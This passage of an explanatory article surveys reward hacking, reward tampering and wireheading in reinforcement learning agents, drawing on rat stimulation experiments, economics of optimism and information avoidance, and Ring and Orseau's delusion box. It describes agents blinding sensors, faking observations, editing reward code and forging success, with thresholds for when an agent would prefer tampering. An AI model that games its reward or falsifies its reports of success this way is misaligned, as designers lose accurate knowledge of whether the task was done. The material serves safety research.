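# Agents that deceive or limit themselves to manage their own reward, and what this shows about reward tampering

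## How an agent can gain by changing what it takes in

Reward tampering occurs when a learning agent interferes with the process that produces its own reward. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a number called reward. Designers choose the reward so that the agent collects it by doing some task. But the number reaches the agent through sensors, memory and code, and an agent that can act on those may find it easier to change the number than to do the task. Some ways of doing this look self-defeating because they leave the agent worse informed or temporarily worse off, even though it collects more reward. For example, the agent may blind a sensor, avoid whatever would lower its score, temporarily deprive itself, or expect less than the evidence warrants.

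### The parts of the loop

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a standard textbook (Russell and Norvig, 1995), defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. A reinforcement learning agent repeatedly takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. The reward function is the rule or program that turns information about the world into the reward.

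Later reward usually counts for less than reward now. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies reward once for each step of delay, so that with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps late is worth about 0.35. The agent tries to make the discounted total as large as possible. Since it rarely knows that total in advance, it keeps a value estimate $\hat V$, its own prediction of the reward still to come from a given situation. The prediction error is the gap between what the agent got and what it expected. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write it as

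$$r + \gamma \hat V(\text{new situation}) - \hat V(\text{old situation}).$$

If an agent expects a total discounted reward of 5, receives 1, and still expects 5 from there on, its prediction error at $\gamma = 0.9$ is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 - 5 = 0.5$. Ordinary agents pursue reward and use this error, or surprise, only to correct their estimates, but a designer could make the surprise itself the reward.

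### A robot and its camera

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office robot that earns reward for seeing no messes. The robot could earn that reward by cleaning, but also by disabling its camera or covering the messes with something the camera cannot see through. A robot rewarded for each mess it cleans might make new messes to clean up.

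A version of this robot can carry some arithmetic. Its reward depends on a single reading, the share of the visible floor that its camera reports as clean. Suppose the reading starts at 0.5. A step of cleaning brings it to 0.9 (people keep walking through, so it never gets to 1), and a step without cleaning lowers it by 0.2. The robot has six steps, and these are some of the things it can do with them:

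- Clean at every step.
- Tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, which fixes the reading at 1.
- Drive into the one room nobody uses, where the floor is spotless and the reading is also 1.
- Leave the dirt for two steps and clean on the third, so that each clean-up makes a bigger difference. The readings are then 0.3, 0.1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9.
- Clean at every step, but hold its own forecast of the next reading down at 0.4 when it has every reason to expect 0.9.

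The reward for each of these depends on the rule the designers choose. They could reward the level of cleanliness (the reading itself), improvement (the change since the last step), or beating the forecast (the reading minus the robot's forecast). If they reward improvement, they must also decide whether to penalize a fall in the reading. The totals below leave out discounting and, except in the last row, assume accurate forecasts.

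| | Level | Improvement, falls free | Improvement, falls charged | Beating the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean at every step | 5.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Photograph over the lens | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay in the clean room | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Clean every third step | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Clean, with a low forecast | 5.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

When the reward is the level of cleanliness the robot sees, using the photograph or the unused room earns more than cleaning, and letting dirt build up is the worst plan. If the robot is instead rewarded for improvement and not penalized for declines, letting dirt build up earns three times as much as cleaning diligently. Russell and Norvig had already warned of a similar problem in a footnote about a vacuuming agent. If success is measured by dirt removed, they noted, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt every morning. When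 improvement is rewarded, the robot can earn even more from the photograph by repeatedly removing and replacing it. If it looks at the real, uncleaned floor and then at the spotless picture three times, it earns 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, for a total of 2.4.

This has happened to learning programs. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quote a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. In Klassen's smaller version, each move gives a reward of −1, a move towards the goal adds a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. Moving forward and then back gives a total reward of 1, so without discounting, repeating this forever yields more reward than reaching the goal.

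The fix is to subtract reward when the reading falls. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every situation $s$ and adds a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. It proves that adding this bonus never changes which behaviour is best. In the robot's third column, rises and falls cancel in the same way, leaving only the last reading minus the first. Cleaning every third step now ties with steady cleaning at 0.4, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ it drops to 0.23, because the losses come before the gains.

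This fix doesn't remove the gain from the photograph, however. The agent gets 0.5 in the first step and keeps it. The theorem doesn't help either, because it guarantees that whatever was best under the original reward stays best. If that reward was the camera reading, the photograph was already the best option.

In the last column, an accurate forecaster earns nothing, whatever it does. This is a simple case of a result that Daswani and Leike prove: an agent that knows its world has an expected prediction error of zero. They trace positive errors to luck, which averages out, and to "pessimism", meaning that the agent expects less reward than the environment provides. A robot that wants to keep earning reward from surprise therefore has to stay pessimistic. If its forecast starts at 0.4 and moves halfway to the true reading after every step, as a learning agent's would, it earns about 1.0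 over the six steps instead of 3.0. To earn the full 3.0, the robot needs a way to stop its low forecast from updating.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a program that behaves like the robot that hides dirt. It controls a simulated cleaner on a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin. The cleaner can carry dirt to the bin or lay a rug over it. A simple sensor gives a reward for every cell that does not look dirty, and a second score, which the program never receives, counts the dirt that reaches the bin. Osei first tried two hand-written strategies on 20 layouts, and their sensor scores were almost equal. The one that only laid rugs scored 24.0 on the sensor and 0 on the hidden score, while the one that carried dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and 3.6. Yet the network that Osei trained on the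 sensor's reward for 500 episodes laid two rugs and finished with a sensor score of 23 and a hidden score of 0. It probably learned to use rugs because laying one takes a single action, while delivering dirt takes a series of them.

Osei then added a penalty for laying rugs and for ending with dirt still in hand, together with recorded examples of honest cleaning. The new program also scored 23 on the sensor, but it laid no rugs and delivered two of the four patches. It is unclear how much the penalty contributed, because in an earlier version, newer experience overwrote the recorded examples and performance slid back towards that of the first program. All of these results come from one fixed layout with a loophole that Osei built on purpose, so they are evidence that a plain learner will exploit a loophole when there is one, but not much evidence of how common loopholes are.

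### Self-deception, self-limitation and patience

The photograph and the low forecast are cases of self-deception, in which the agent makes its own input, memory or estimates less accurate because this increases its reward. The term is slightly misleading because nobody has to be fooled. The robot can keep a perfect record of having taped up the photograph and still receive a reward of 1 at every step, since the reward function uses the camera input and not the record.

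In self-limitation, by contrast, the agent reduces its own input, reward or power to act because it benefits from this later. The robot in the unused room sees the floor in front of it accurately, but it sees much less than it could have. When falls carry no penalty, the robot that lets dirt build up gets no reward for two steps and then 0.8 on the third, whereas cleaning would have brought it 0.4 immediately.

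Any sensible planner will give up reward now for more later, so not every case of this is a trick. Suppose the robot's dust bin is full, which keeps the reading from going above 0.6. When the reward is the level, six steps of cleaning with a full bin earn 3.6. If the robot spends the first step emptying the bin, the reading drops to 0.3, but the next five steps earn 0.9 each and the total is 4.8. The designers would be pleased with that, but not with the robot that cleans every third step, which leaves the floor 57 per cent clean on average when it could have been 90 per cent clean.

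Both robots accept a dip in reward and then collect a larger one, so an observer could not tell them apart from their rewards alone. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which encourages the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. Patience raises both, whereas the robot's tricks raise the observed reward and either leave the intended reward unchanged or lower it.

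Russell and Norvig insisted for a related reason that outside observers should set the measure of success. They wrote that some agents, if asked how satisfied they are with their own performance, "would delude themselves", and they mention people who fail to get something and then decide they never wanted it. An outside standard removes the low forecast, but it does much less about the photograph, because the robot still receives that standard through its own camera.

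### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

All of the robot's tricks are reward hacking, which means scoring highly under a reward function in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the scoring rule is at fault and cases where the environment has a glitch or omission that the agent can exploit, but acknowledges that the distinction is fuzzy.

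Reward tampering is a narrower category, which Everitt and colleagues limit to inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. They divide it into two types. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the reward function, as the robot would if it edited its own code to return 1 whatever the camera showed. In input tampering, the agent falsifies the information the function uses without changing the function. The photograph is a clear example. A formal counterpart is the delusion box, a device in a mathematical model that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Lowering the forecast is also input tampering if the reward function uses the forecast.

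Letting dirt build up involves no tampering, because the camera and the code both work as built. The unused room is harder to classify, because the robot does influence what information reaches its reward function. But it falsifies nothing, so on the stricter reading the robot is hacking without tampering.

Gaming a flawed reward function and tampering with reward require different fixes. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), better reward functions can in principle deal with gaming, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward function. For example, improving the robot's dirt detector won't help while the detector is pointed at a photograph.

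Wireheading is the older and looser term, and it goes back to experiments with electrodes in rats' brains. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, was studying a region of the rat midbrain, and Peter Milner, a graduate student there, taught him to place the electrodes. Thompson (1999), in the memoir *James Olds*, reprints Olds's account. One electrode landed in the wrong part of the brain, and that rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received a mild current. Olds then kept the rat from food for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at both ends and the current available halfway down one arm. Every time, the rat stopped where the current was available and never reached the food. Another rat, given a lever that switched on the current, pressed it about once every five seconds.

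*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports the systematic version of the experiment. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each rat spent three hours with a lever that delivered current and half an hour with one that did not. The experimenters compared the two periods to measure how much the rat valued stimulation at that site. Rats worked for the current at some sites, avoided it at others, and were indifferent to it at many more. At the best sites, Olds and Milner called its control over behaviour "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward" previously used on animals. Critics suggested that the lever-pressing was a kind of seizure. Olds responded in 1956 by showing that rats learned mazes for the current much as hungry rats learn them for food, which would be hard to do during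 a seizure.

The story has been slightly exaggerated in retelling. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. Olds's account of the first animals supports the claim about eating, but when he turned off the current, the rat at the lever pressed it about seven more times and went to sleep. The claim that the rats felt pleasure is a further inference. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, recalls that psychologists at the time equated reinforcement with reward and reward with pleasure, so the finding became known almost immediately as a discovery about pleasure.

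The rats' case is closer to the robot's edited code than to the photograph, because their eyes and noses worked as before and the current bypassed them. Later writers have used "wireheading" in different senses. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reserves it for rewriting the code of the reward function. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) ties it to the observation channel. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) applies it to both, and also to an agent that edits its own beliefs.

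Unlike most of these imagined machines, the rats did not plan anything. The experimenters put in the wire, and the first rat needed two to five minutes of trial and error to learn what the lever did. An agent can evidently start wireheading without any idea of what reward is, if it comes across the lever and its learning strengthens whatever it did just before the reward.

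## Why people ration their pleasures and shade their beliefs

People can trigger some of their own reward directly, as Olds's rats could with a wire in the brain. Anyone can get a little pleasure from daydreaming about a prize, replaying an old triumph or deciding that a card game matters, even though nothing in the world has changed. Psychologists and economists asked what limits this, and how it affects people's beliefs, before researchers built formal models of machines that tamper with their reward.

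### Reward that spoils when taken freely

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2013) thinks people can produce a great deal of reward for themselves by imagination alone. He calls this endogenous reward, and solitaire is one of his main examples. On the usual account of learning, a win at cards feels good because it predicts something good in itself, such as food. A win at solitaire predicts nothing of the kind, so Ainslie concludes that players make the reward themselves.

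If so, it is puzzling that people do anything else. Ainslie's explanation is that endogenous reward uses up an appetite, such as suspense, curiosity or interest, and that people are too impatient to let the appetite build. Experiments suggest that humans and other animals discount delayed reward along a hyperbola, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose, for example, that a reward's value is divided by (1 + hours of delay), and that the ending of a detective story is worth 6 to a reader who skips to it and 10 if she reads for another hour first. Five hours beforehand, she values skipping at 6/6 = 1 and reading on at 10/7, or about 1.4, so she plans to read on. Once she can skip immediately, skipping is worth 6 and reading on only 5, so she now prefers to skip. With a constant discount factor, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, her preference would never reverse.

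The same impatience affects eating when food is unlimited. People can make rules about snacking, but they cannot easily stop themselves from thinking ahead, so a purely imaginary pleasure ends almost as soon as it starts.

The remedy, on this theory, is to take the reward only on occasions that are rare or surprising and that nobody can produce at will. The rules of solitaire provide such occasions. A player can win at once with one illegal move, but she soon learns that the game stops mattering if she cheats. She also can't make the game matter just by deciding that it does. Ainslie expects that if an eccentric billionaire offered him a million dollars to make the next turn of the cards extremely important to him, he couldn't do it. A game has to become important through play, and it can become very important. In a novel by Robert Coover that Ainslie discusses, a lonely accountant runs an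 imaginary baseball league with dice, and his whole life falls into crisis when a rare roll requires him to kill his favourite player.

This kind of self-limitation is worthwhile only because people have an appetite to protect. The robot with a photograph over its lens has no such appetite, so its sixth reading of 1 is worth as much as its first.

Economists normally assume that people want accurate beliefs because these lead to better decisions. Ainslie's theory adds that facts are useful because they are scarce. A person gets little from an invented success because she can invent one at any time, whereas real successes depend on events outside her control. Practical goals therefore make the best occasions for endogenous reward, as long as she believes that she is pursuing them for practical reasons. Suppose her job has become too easy to be exciting. Obstacles would bring back the suspense,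 but if she notices that she is creating them, the job turns into a game and loses its importance. So she has reason to stay realistic about the world while overlooking her own motives. Ainslie suggests that some people who habitually risk being late think they are saving time, when part of the attraction is the gamble. Others buy discounted concert tickets and then sit through music they don't expect to enjoy, because staying at home would spoil the belief that they had found a bargain.

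Ainslie himself raises several of the main objections. Psychologists use reward to explain why people repeat one behaviour and not another, so the explanation looks circular if the behaviour consists of producing reward. The appetite is meant to avoid this circularity, but he offers no way of measuring it apart from the enjoyment it is supposed to explain, and he acknowledges that there are hardly any benchmarks for telling one such appetite from another. It is also unclear which rewards count as endogenous. People may have an innate readiness to enjoy a smile, and hypnosis can change how a surgeon's knife feels, so at the extreme all human reward might count.

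There is little controlled evidence either way. Ainslie cites an experiment by Hsee and colleagues in which students could hand in paperwork nearby or 15 minutes' walk away, and received a chocolate in either place. Most walked only when the distant site had a different kind of chocolate, whichever kind that was, and the walkers reported being happier than those who stayed. This result fits the theory, but fits equally well with the simpler idea that people dislike idleness and want an excuse to move.

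The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives a different explanation of why creatures that can set their own rewards don't live in constant bliss. An animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs or being eaten would not survive for long. This would explain why evolution limited people's ability to reward themselves, but not why the limit should be an appetite. A machine that its owners keep running and repair doesn't face the same selection pressure.

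### When anticipation counts as reward

In the standard economic theory of choice, a forecast is valuable only as a guide to decisions. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended the theory to people who have feelings about the future while they wait for it, and showed that such people may make plans they later want to abandon. For example, someone who worries easily may feel calmer all year because she plans to move her savings somewhere safe in December. By December she has already enjoyed the calm, and a riskier investment with a higher return looks better.

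If people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, a flattering forecast will please them more than an accurate one. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Brunnermeier and Parker worked out how optimistic such a person should be. Their agent makes the best decisions she can given her beliefs, and her well-being at any moment depends partly on the future she expects. Her beliefs are the ones that maximize her average well-being over her lifetime, calculated using the true probabilities of events. Optimism leads her to make worse decisions because she acts on it. She cannot enjoy expecting to be rich tomorrow and still save like someone who expects to be poor. She also cannot believe that something impossible will happen, so she can be certain of winning a lottery only if she has a ticket.

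An illustration with invented numbers shows the trade-off. An agent can put any amount $x$ into a project whose true chance of success is $p = 0.5$. Success brings in $x$, and the investment costs $x^2/2$ whether or not it succeeds. If she believes that the chance is $q$, she invests $x = q$, because that maximizes $qx - x^2/2$, and she looks forward to a result of $q^2/2$. Her realised result, on average, is $pq - q^2/2$. If anticipation counts for a fifth as much as the result itself, her total is

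$$pq - \frac{q^2}{2} + 0.2 \times \frac{q^2}{2}.$$

| Believed chance $q$ | Realised result | Added by anticipation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accurate) | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| 0.625 | 0.117 | 0.039 | 0.156 |
| 0.75 | 0.094 | 0.056 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The best belief is 0.625, which lowers the realised result from 0.125 to about 0.117 but raises the total from 0.150 to about 0.156. Optimism helps here because a small change to the best possible decision hardly worsens the result. Raising the belief from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the result by 0.00005 and adds about 0.001 in anticipation, twenty times as much. Economists call the gain first-order because it grows in proportion to the bias, and the loss second-order because it grows with the square of the bias. At a belief of 0.75, the loss cancels the gain and the agent is no better off than with the truth.

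The weight on anticipation matters greatly. Brunnermeier and Parker's two-period investment problem gives anticipation the same weight as the result. With equal weights, the agent in the illustration would do best to be certain of success, even though her average result would then be zero. Brunnermeier and Parker's investors stop short of certainty because they never risk everything, since the value of an extra dollar to them grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. They still take bigger risks than investors with accurate beliefs, or bet in the opposite direction, and they may buy lottery-like assets that lose money on average.

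Brunnermeier and Parker argue that realists need not drive such people out of the market, because their agents become more accurate when mistakes are more harmful, which makes them harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias, and because many markets favour those who take more risk. It is less clear who picks the beliefs, since an agent who knew that the chance was 0.5 could not simply decide to believe it was 0.625. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the selection as hardwired and subconscious, so their agents do not know that they may be biased. A training process that adjusted an artificial agent to raise the same total could push its forecasts upward in the same way, without the agent planning it.

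The direction of the bias depends on how the forecast enters the reward. An agent that earns reward for the forecast itself does best by expecting too much, unlike the cleaning robot, which earned reward for beating its forecast and did best by expecting too little. People's optimism also leads them to worse decisions, because they act on the same beliefs that they enjoy. A machine might be able to act on different beliefs from the ones that earn it reward. If the agent in the illustration could invest 0.5, as an accurate agent would, while earning reward for a forecast of certain success, its total would be $0.125 + 0.2 \times 0.375 = 0.200$, which is higher than any total in the table. A designer who lets an agent collect reward for its forecasts would therefore want the same forecasts to guide its actions, though some bias would still increase the agent's reward.

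### People who would rather not know

People find it easier to stay optimistic when they avoid the evidence. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews research on people who know that some information exists and would decline it even if it were free. People also avoid information in ways other than not looking. In an experiment by Brock and Balloun, listeners could press a button to remove static from a recorded speech, and smokers pressed it more eagerly when the speech denied that smoking causes cancer. Berglas and Jones gave people a test, which for some contained insoluble questions, and then praised them for their results. Those who had faced the insoluble questions must have known that they had been lucky. When offered a choice of drugs before a second test, they were more likely than the others to pick one that would supposedly make them do worse. A bad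 result would then reveal nothing about their ability.

Some of the cleanest evidence comes from people who pay to avoid medical information. Ganguly and Tasoff offered participants tests for two herpes viruses. Five per cent gave up $10 to avoid the result for the first, and 16 per cent for the second, which most participants considered more serious. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18 per cent of those who had taken a test never returned for the result. Only 23 per cent of those who didn't return said they stayed away out of fear, or about 4 per cent of everyone tested. So fear leads some people to avoid useful medical information, but in these cases they are a minority.

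Investors' behavior shows that looking at an account balance can be a pleasure in itself. They check their retirement accounts more often after the market has risen, and some check repeatedly over the weekend, when the market is closed and the balance cannot have changed.

People can also avoid information for strategic reasons, even when the belief itself would bring no pleasure or pain. Golman and colleagues mention a union leader who does not ask the members whether they would accept management's first offer, because not knowing strengthens the union's position. Another explanation for avoiding information is that people dread disappointment more than they welcome good news. On its own, this predicts far too much avoidance, since people in some experiments pay for information that cannot help them. People are also more likely to want information they can use. When Yaniv and colleagues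 asked people about hypothetical genetic tests, between 33 and 47 per cent wanted one for an untreatable condition, compared with 80 to 93 per cent when a treatment existed.

Economists studying optimal expectations have looked most closely at Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. A child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the gene expansion that causes it. A test that predicts the disease perfectly has existed since 1993, but there is no cure. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) used data on 1,001 people at risk who had not taken the test when they joined a study. Fewer than 10 per cent took it over about ten years.

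Untested people were very optimistic. Among those whose signs made examiners at least 99 per cent sure they had the disease, the average person put the chance at 52 per cent, and 11 per cent said there was no chance at all. People also acted on this optimism. Those who knew they carried the gene expansion were more than twice as likely to have retired as those who knew they did not, but people who were unsure retired at the same rate as the non-carriers, even when their symptoms implied a risk of 90 per cent or more. Oster and colleagues argue that a high cost of testing might explain why few people take the test, but cannot explain beliefs that are so far off. Optimal expectations can explain both. They also fit the finding that people at higher risk were more likely to get tested, because living as if healthy becomes a worse mistake as the risk rises.

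Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, propose that patients miss their own impairments because the disease damages the brain circuits needed to recognise them, not because missing them is comforting. Patients overrate their own abilities but can judge other people's accurately, and in one study half of the known carriers who developed visible symptoms did not notice them at first. Two patterns in Oster and colleagues' data also fit this account better. People's estimates of their risk barely rise as their symptoms get worse, and the share who put their risk at zero is highest among those with the clearest symptoms. In the optimal expectations model, that share can never rise with the true risk.

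Brain damage cannot explain why people without the gene expansion also avoid the test, or why some people pay to avoid a herpes result. But it could explain extreme denial by people with obvious symptoms, so their denial is poor evidence for optimal expectations, and the behaviour of people who still feel well is better evidence.

Even there, other mechanisms could be at work. Gershman suggests that people seek good surprises and avoid bad ones. People who expect too much will, on average, be disappointed by the truth, so they have a reason to put off learning it, while people who expect too little should want to learn it early. This account predicts much the same behavior in optimists as the theory of optimal expectations, but it doesn't assume that people take pleasure in the forecast itself.

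Optimism also doesn't easily explain why a woman would avoid a test out of fear. If she sincerely believed that she was healthy, she would have little to fear, so she presumably suspects that she is ill. Oster and colleagues address this by assuming that people decide about the test first and settle on a belief afterwards. The comfort of optimism may not last, though. Smith and colleagues studied people who had undergone bowel surgery and found that those with an irreversible operation were as happy as the general population within six months. Those whose operation might be reversible started out slightly happier but became steadily more miserable.

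### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that people could plug into to have any experiences they wanted. It does for a person roughly what a delusion box does for an artificial agent. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) explains that Nozick used it against hedonism, the view that only pleasure has value in itself. If pleasure were all that mattered, people should want to plug in, and Nozick took their reluctance to mean that they value reality too. *An Intentionalist Refutation of the "Experience Machine" Debate* (Agheli, 2020) describes two more devices he added, a transformation machine that turns people into whatever they wish to be and a result machine that brings about any consequence they want. Nozick expected most people to turn these down as well. Because the result machine's effects are real, a person who refused it would have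 to care about doing things herself, not only about how the world turns out.

According to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Dan Weijers found that only 16 per cent of 79 people said they would plug into Nozick's original machine. But people may refuse because they prefer the life they already have (status quo bias) or because they don't trust the machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Weijers therefore tried to write a version relatively free of these influences. He asked 82 people whether someone else, Boris, should choose a life in the machine, and 54.5 per cent said yes.

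The difference between 16 and 54.5 per cent is too large to be due to chance, though people may recommend to others what they would not do themselves. With so few respondents, 54.5 per cent does not differ reliably from an even split. Weijers concludes that the new version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter to well-being.

Another approach reverses the offer by telling participants that their present lives are a simulation and that they can unplug. They should be keen to leave if they mainly want contact with reality, but many should stay if they mainly want to keep things as they are. De Brigard takes the results as further evidence that psychological biases influence these choices. Some philosophers reply that expert judgement should count for more than surveys of the public, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience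 Machine* discusses as the expertise objection. The encyclopedia also covers a version that replaces the machine with an experience pill.

The philosopher Chad Stevenson argues that when people say whether they would enter an experience machine, they are weighing trade-offs, so their answers do not directly reveal what they find valuable. This would help explain why the answers vary so much. Someone who cares only about pleasure might refuse because she expects the machine to break down, and someone who cares a great deal about reality might accept because her life is unbearable. It would be similarly hard to interpret an artificial agent's refusal of a delusion box, because the agent might care about the world or merely expect the box to fail.

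## The delusion box: agents that falsify their own observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) built a model that separates an agent's doubts about whether a delusion box works from its reasons for wanting to use one. They gave the box to four agents with different aims and argued that all but the knowledge-seeking agent would use it.

### The agent and the box

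All four agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but Ring and Orseau accept this because they want to know what an agent would do if nothing limited its ability to plan.

The agent treats each possible world as a program $q$ that takes in actions and outputs observations. It gives every program a starting weight $\rho(q)$. In AIXI this weight is $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, so simpler worlds get more weight. The agent discards any program that predicts an observation incorrectly. The weight of a history $h$ of actions and observations, written $\rho(h)$, is the total weight of the programs consistent with that history.

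Two more functions describe what the agent wants. The utility function $u(h)$ scores the history so far, and the horizon function $w(t,k)$ sets how much the score at step $k$ matters to an agent planning at step $t$. The agent then chooses its actions with three equations:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

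In the first equation, the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value after history $h$. The second computes that value by averaging over every possible next observation $o$, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to it. The third gives the value of the history once an observation has arrived, which is the weighted score at that step plus the value of the best next action. The utility function takes only actions and observations as input, so the world can affect the agent's score only through what the agent observes.

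Ring and Orseau put the delusion box at this point. They divide the world into an inner environment, where events really happen, and the box, which stands between that environment and the agent. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e$, and the agent receives $o = d(o^e)$, where $d$ is a program that the agent writes. Each action the agent takes consists of a new program for $d$ and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At first $d$ passes everything through unchanged. The cleaning robot's photograph would be a very simple $d$ that returns an image of a spotless floor whatever is in front of the camera.

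The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, and it has to discover the box. It assigns probability $P$ to its world containing one. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored until $P$ is high enough for their arguments to hold.

### How sure the reward-seeker must be

The first agent's utility is its latest reward, a number between 0 and 1 included in each observation. The agent gives equal weight to each of the next $m$ steps and none to later ones. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1.

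Suppose that without the box the agent expects an average reward of $r$ per step. If it uses the box, it gets 1 per step in worlds where the box exists and, at worst, 0 in worlds where it doesn't. Using the box is therefore worth at least $P$. If it leaves the box alone, it gets $r$ in worlds with a box and at most 1 in worlds without, so this is worth at most

$$Pr + (1-P) = 1 - P(1-r).$$

The agent is certain to prefer the box once $P > 1 - P(1-r)$. Moving the last term to the left gives $P(2-r) > 1$, or

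$$P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

With $r = 0.6$ the threshold is $1/1.4$, or about 0.71. At $P = 0.8$, using the box is worth at least 0.8 and not using it at most 0.68, so using it is better. At $P = 0.7$, using it is worth at least 0.70 and not using it at most 0.72, so these bounds don't show which is better.

The figure of 0.71 is an upper limit, and the agent may well switch to the box at a much lower $P$, because the calculation uses the assumptions least favorable to the box. It assumes that an agent that tries to use a nonexistent box earns nothing, while an agent that never tries earns a perfect reward in the same world. Suppose instead that honest work earns 0.6 in every world. If a failed attempt still earns nothing, the agent switches once $P$ passes 0.6. If the agent still earns 0.6 after a failed attempt, trying the box has an expected reward of $P + 0.6(1-P)$. This is more than 0.6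 for any $P$ above zero, so the agent tries the box as soon as it thinks one might exist.

Increasing the reward for honest work raises this limit, to 0.91 when $r = 0.9$, but the limit reaches certainty only if honest work already earns a perfect reward. Changing how the agent weighs possible worlds doesn't help either. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that the argument works for any $\rho$, not only for AIXI's preference for short programs. A Gödel machine is a proposed agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Ring and Orseau note that it would still use the box, because doing so is an improvement by the agent's own measure.

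The ceiling of 1 on reward makes the agent more cautious than it might otherwise be. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with software for running approximations of AIXI, includes a demonstration with much larger rewards. The agent searches a grid for a dispenser that gives a reward of 100, but one tile lets it alter its sensors so that every later reward is about $10^{16}$. The agent searched normally until this tile came within six steps, the limit of its planning, and then headed straight for it. Afterwards every action gave the same reward, so the agent had no reason to prefer one to another. With rewards this unequal, a one in a hundred trillion chance that the tile works makes it as attractive as a dispenser that gives its reward at every step. But the agent headed for the tile before it had ever stood on it, so its model of the grid must already have included what the tile does. The demonstration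 therefore shows how a planner treats a delusion box it knows about, but doesn't show whether it would have discovered one.

Ring and Orseau's case against the reward-seeker is weakest on discovery, because agents like AIXI sometimes stop exploring too early. In another *AIXIjs* experiment, the agent began with a strong belief that the neighbouring squares were traps that would give it a penalty of 5 per step for ever. It stayed in its corner, taking a penalty of 1 per step, and never learned that there were no traps. An agent with a similarly strong belief that the box was harmful would never try it, and $P$ would stay low.

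This limited exploration offers little reassurance, because researchers regard it as a defect and have designed agents without it. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes BayesExp, an agent that pursues reward but switches to gathering information whenever it expects to learn enough. In the long run, such an agent does about as well as its situation allows in any environment. If there is a working delusion box, a reward-seeking agent does best by using it, so better exploration makes this kind of tampering more likely.

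### Agents that have to blind themselves

The second agent seeks a goal that it can achieve only once. Its utility is 1 at the step when it achieves the goal and 0 at every other step, and each step of delay halves the value of achieving it. The agent judges whether it has succeeded only from its observations, so it can also succeed by programming the box to show it observations that indicate success.

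Suppose that the shortest convincing forgery takes $f$ steps and honest work takes $l$ steps. The forgery is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-f}$, and honest work at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box once

$$P > 2^{f-l}.$$

If the agent can forge success in two steps and achieve it honestly in five, $P$ must be above one in eight for it to choose forgery. If forgery takes one step and the work takes twenty, a $P$ of about one in 500,000 is enough. Under the formula, the agent has no reason to cheat when honest work is as quick as forgery. A goal-seeker that discounts this steeply is therefore most tempted by the box during long tasks, when its designers would most like to leave it unsupervised.

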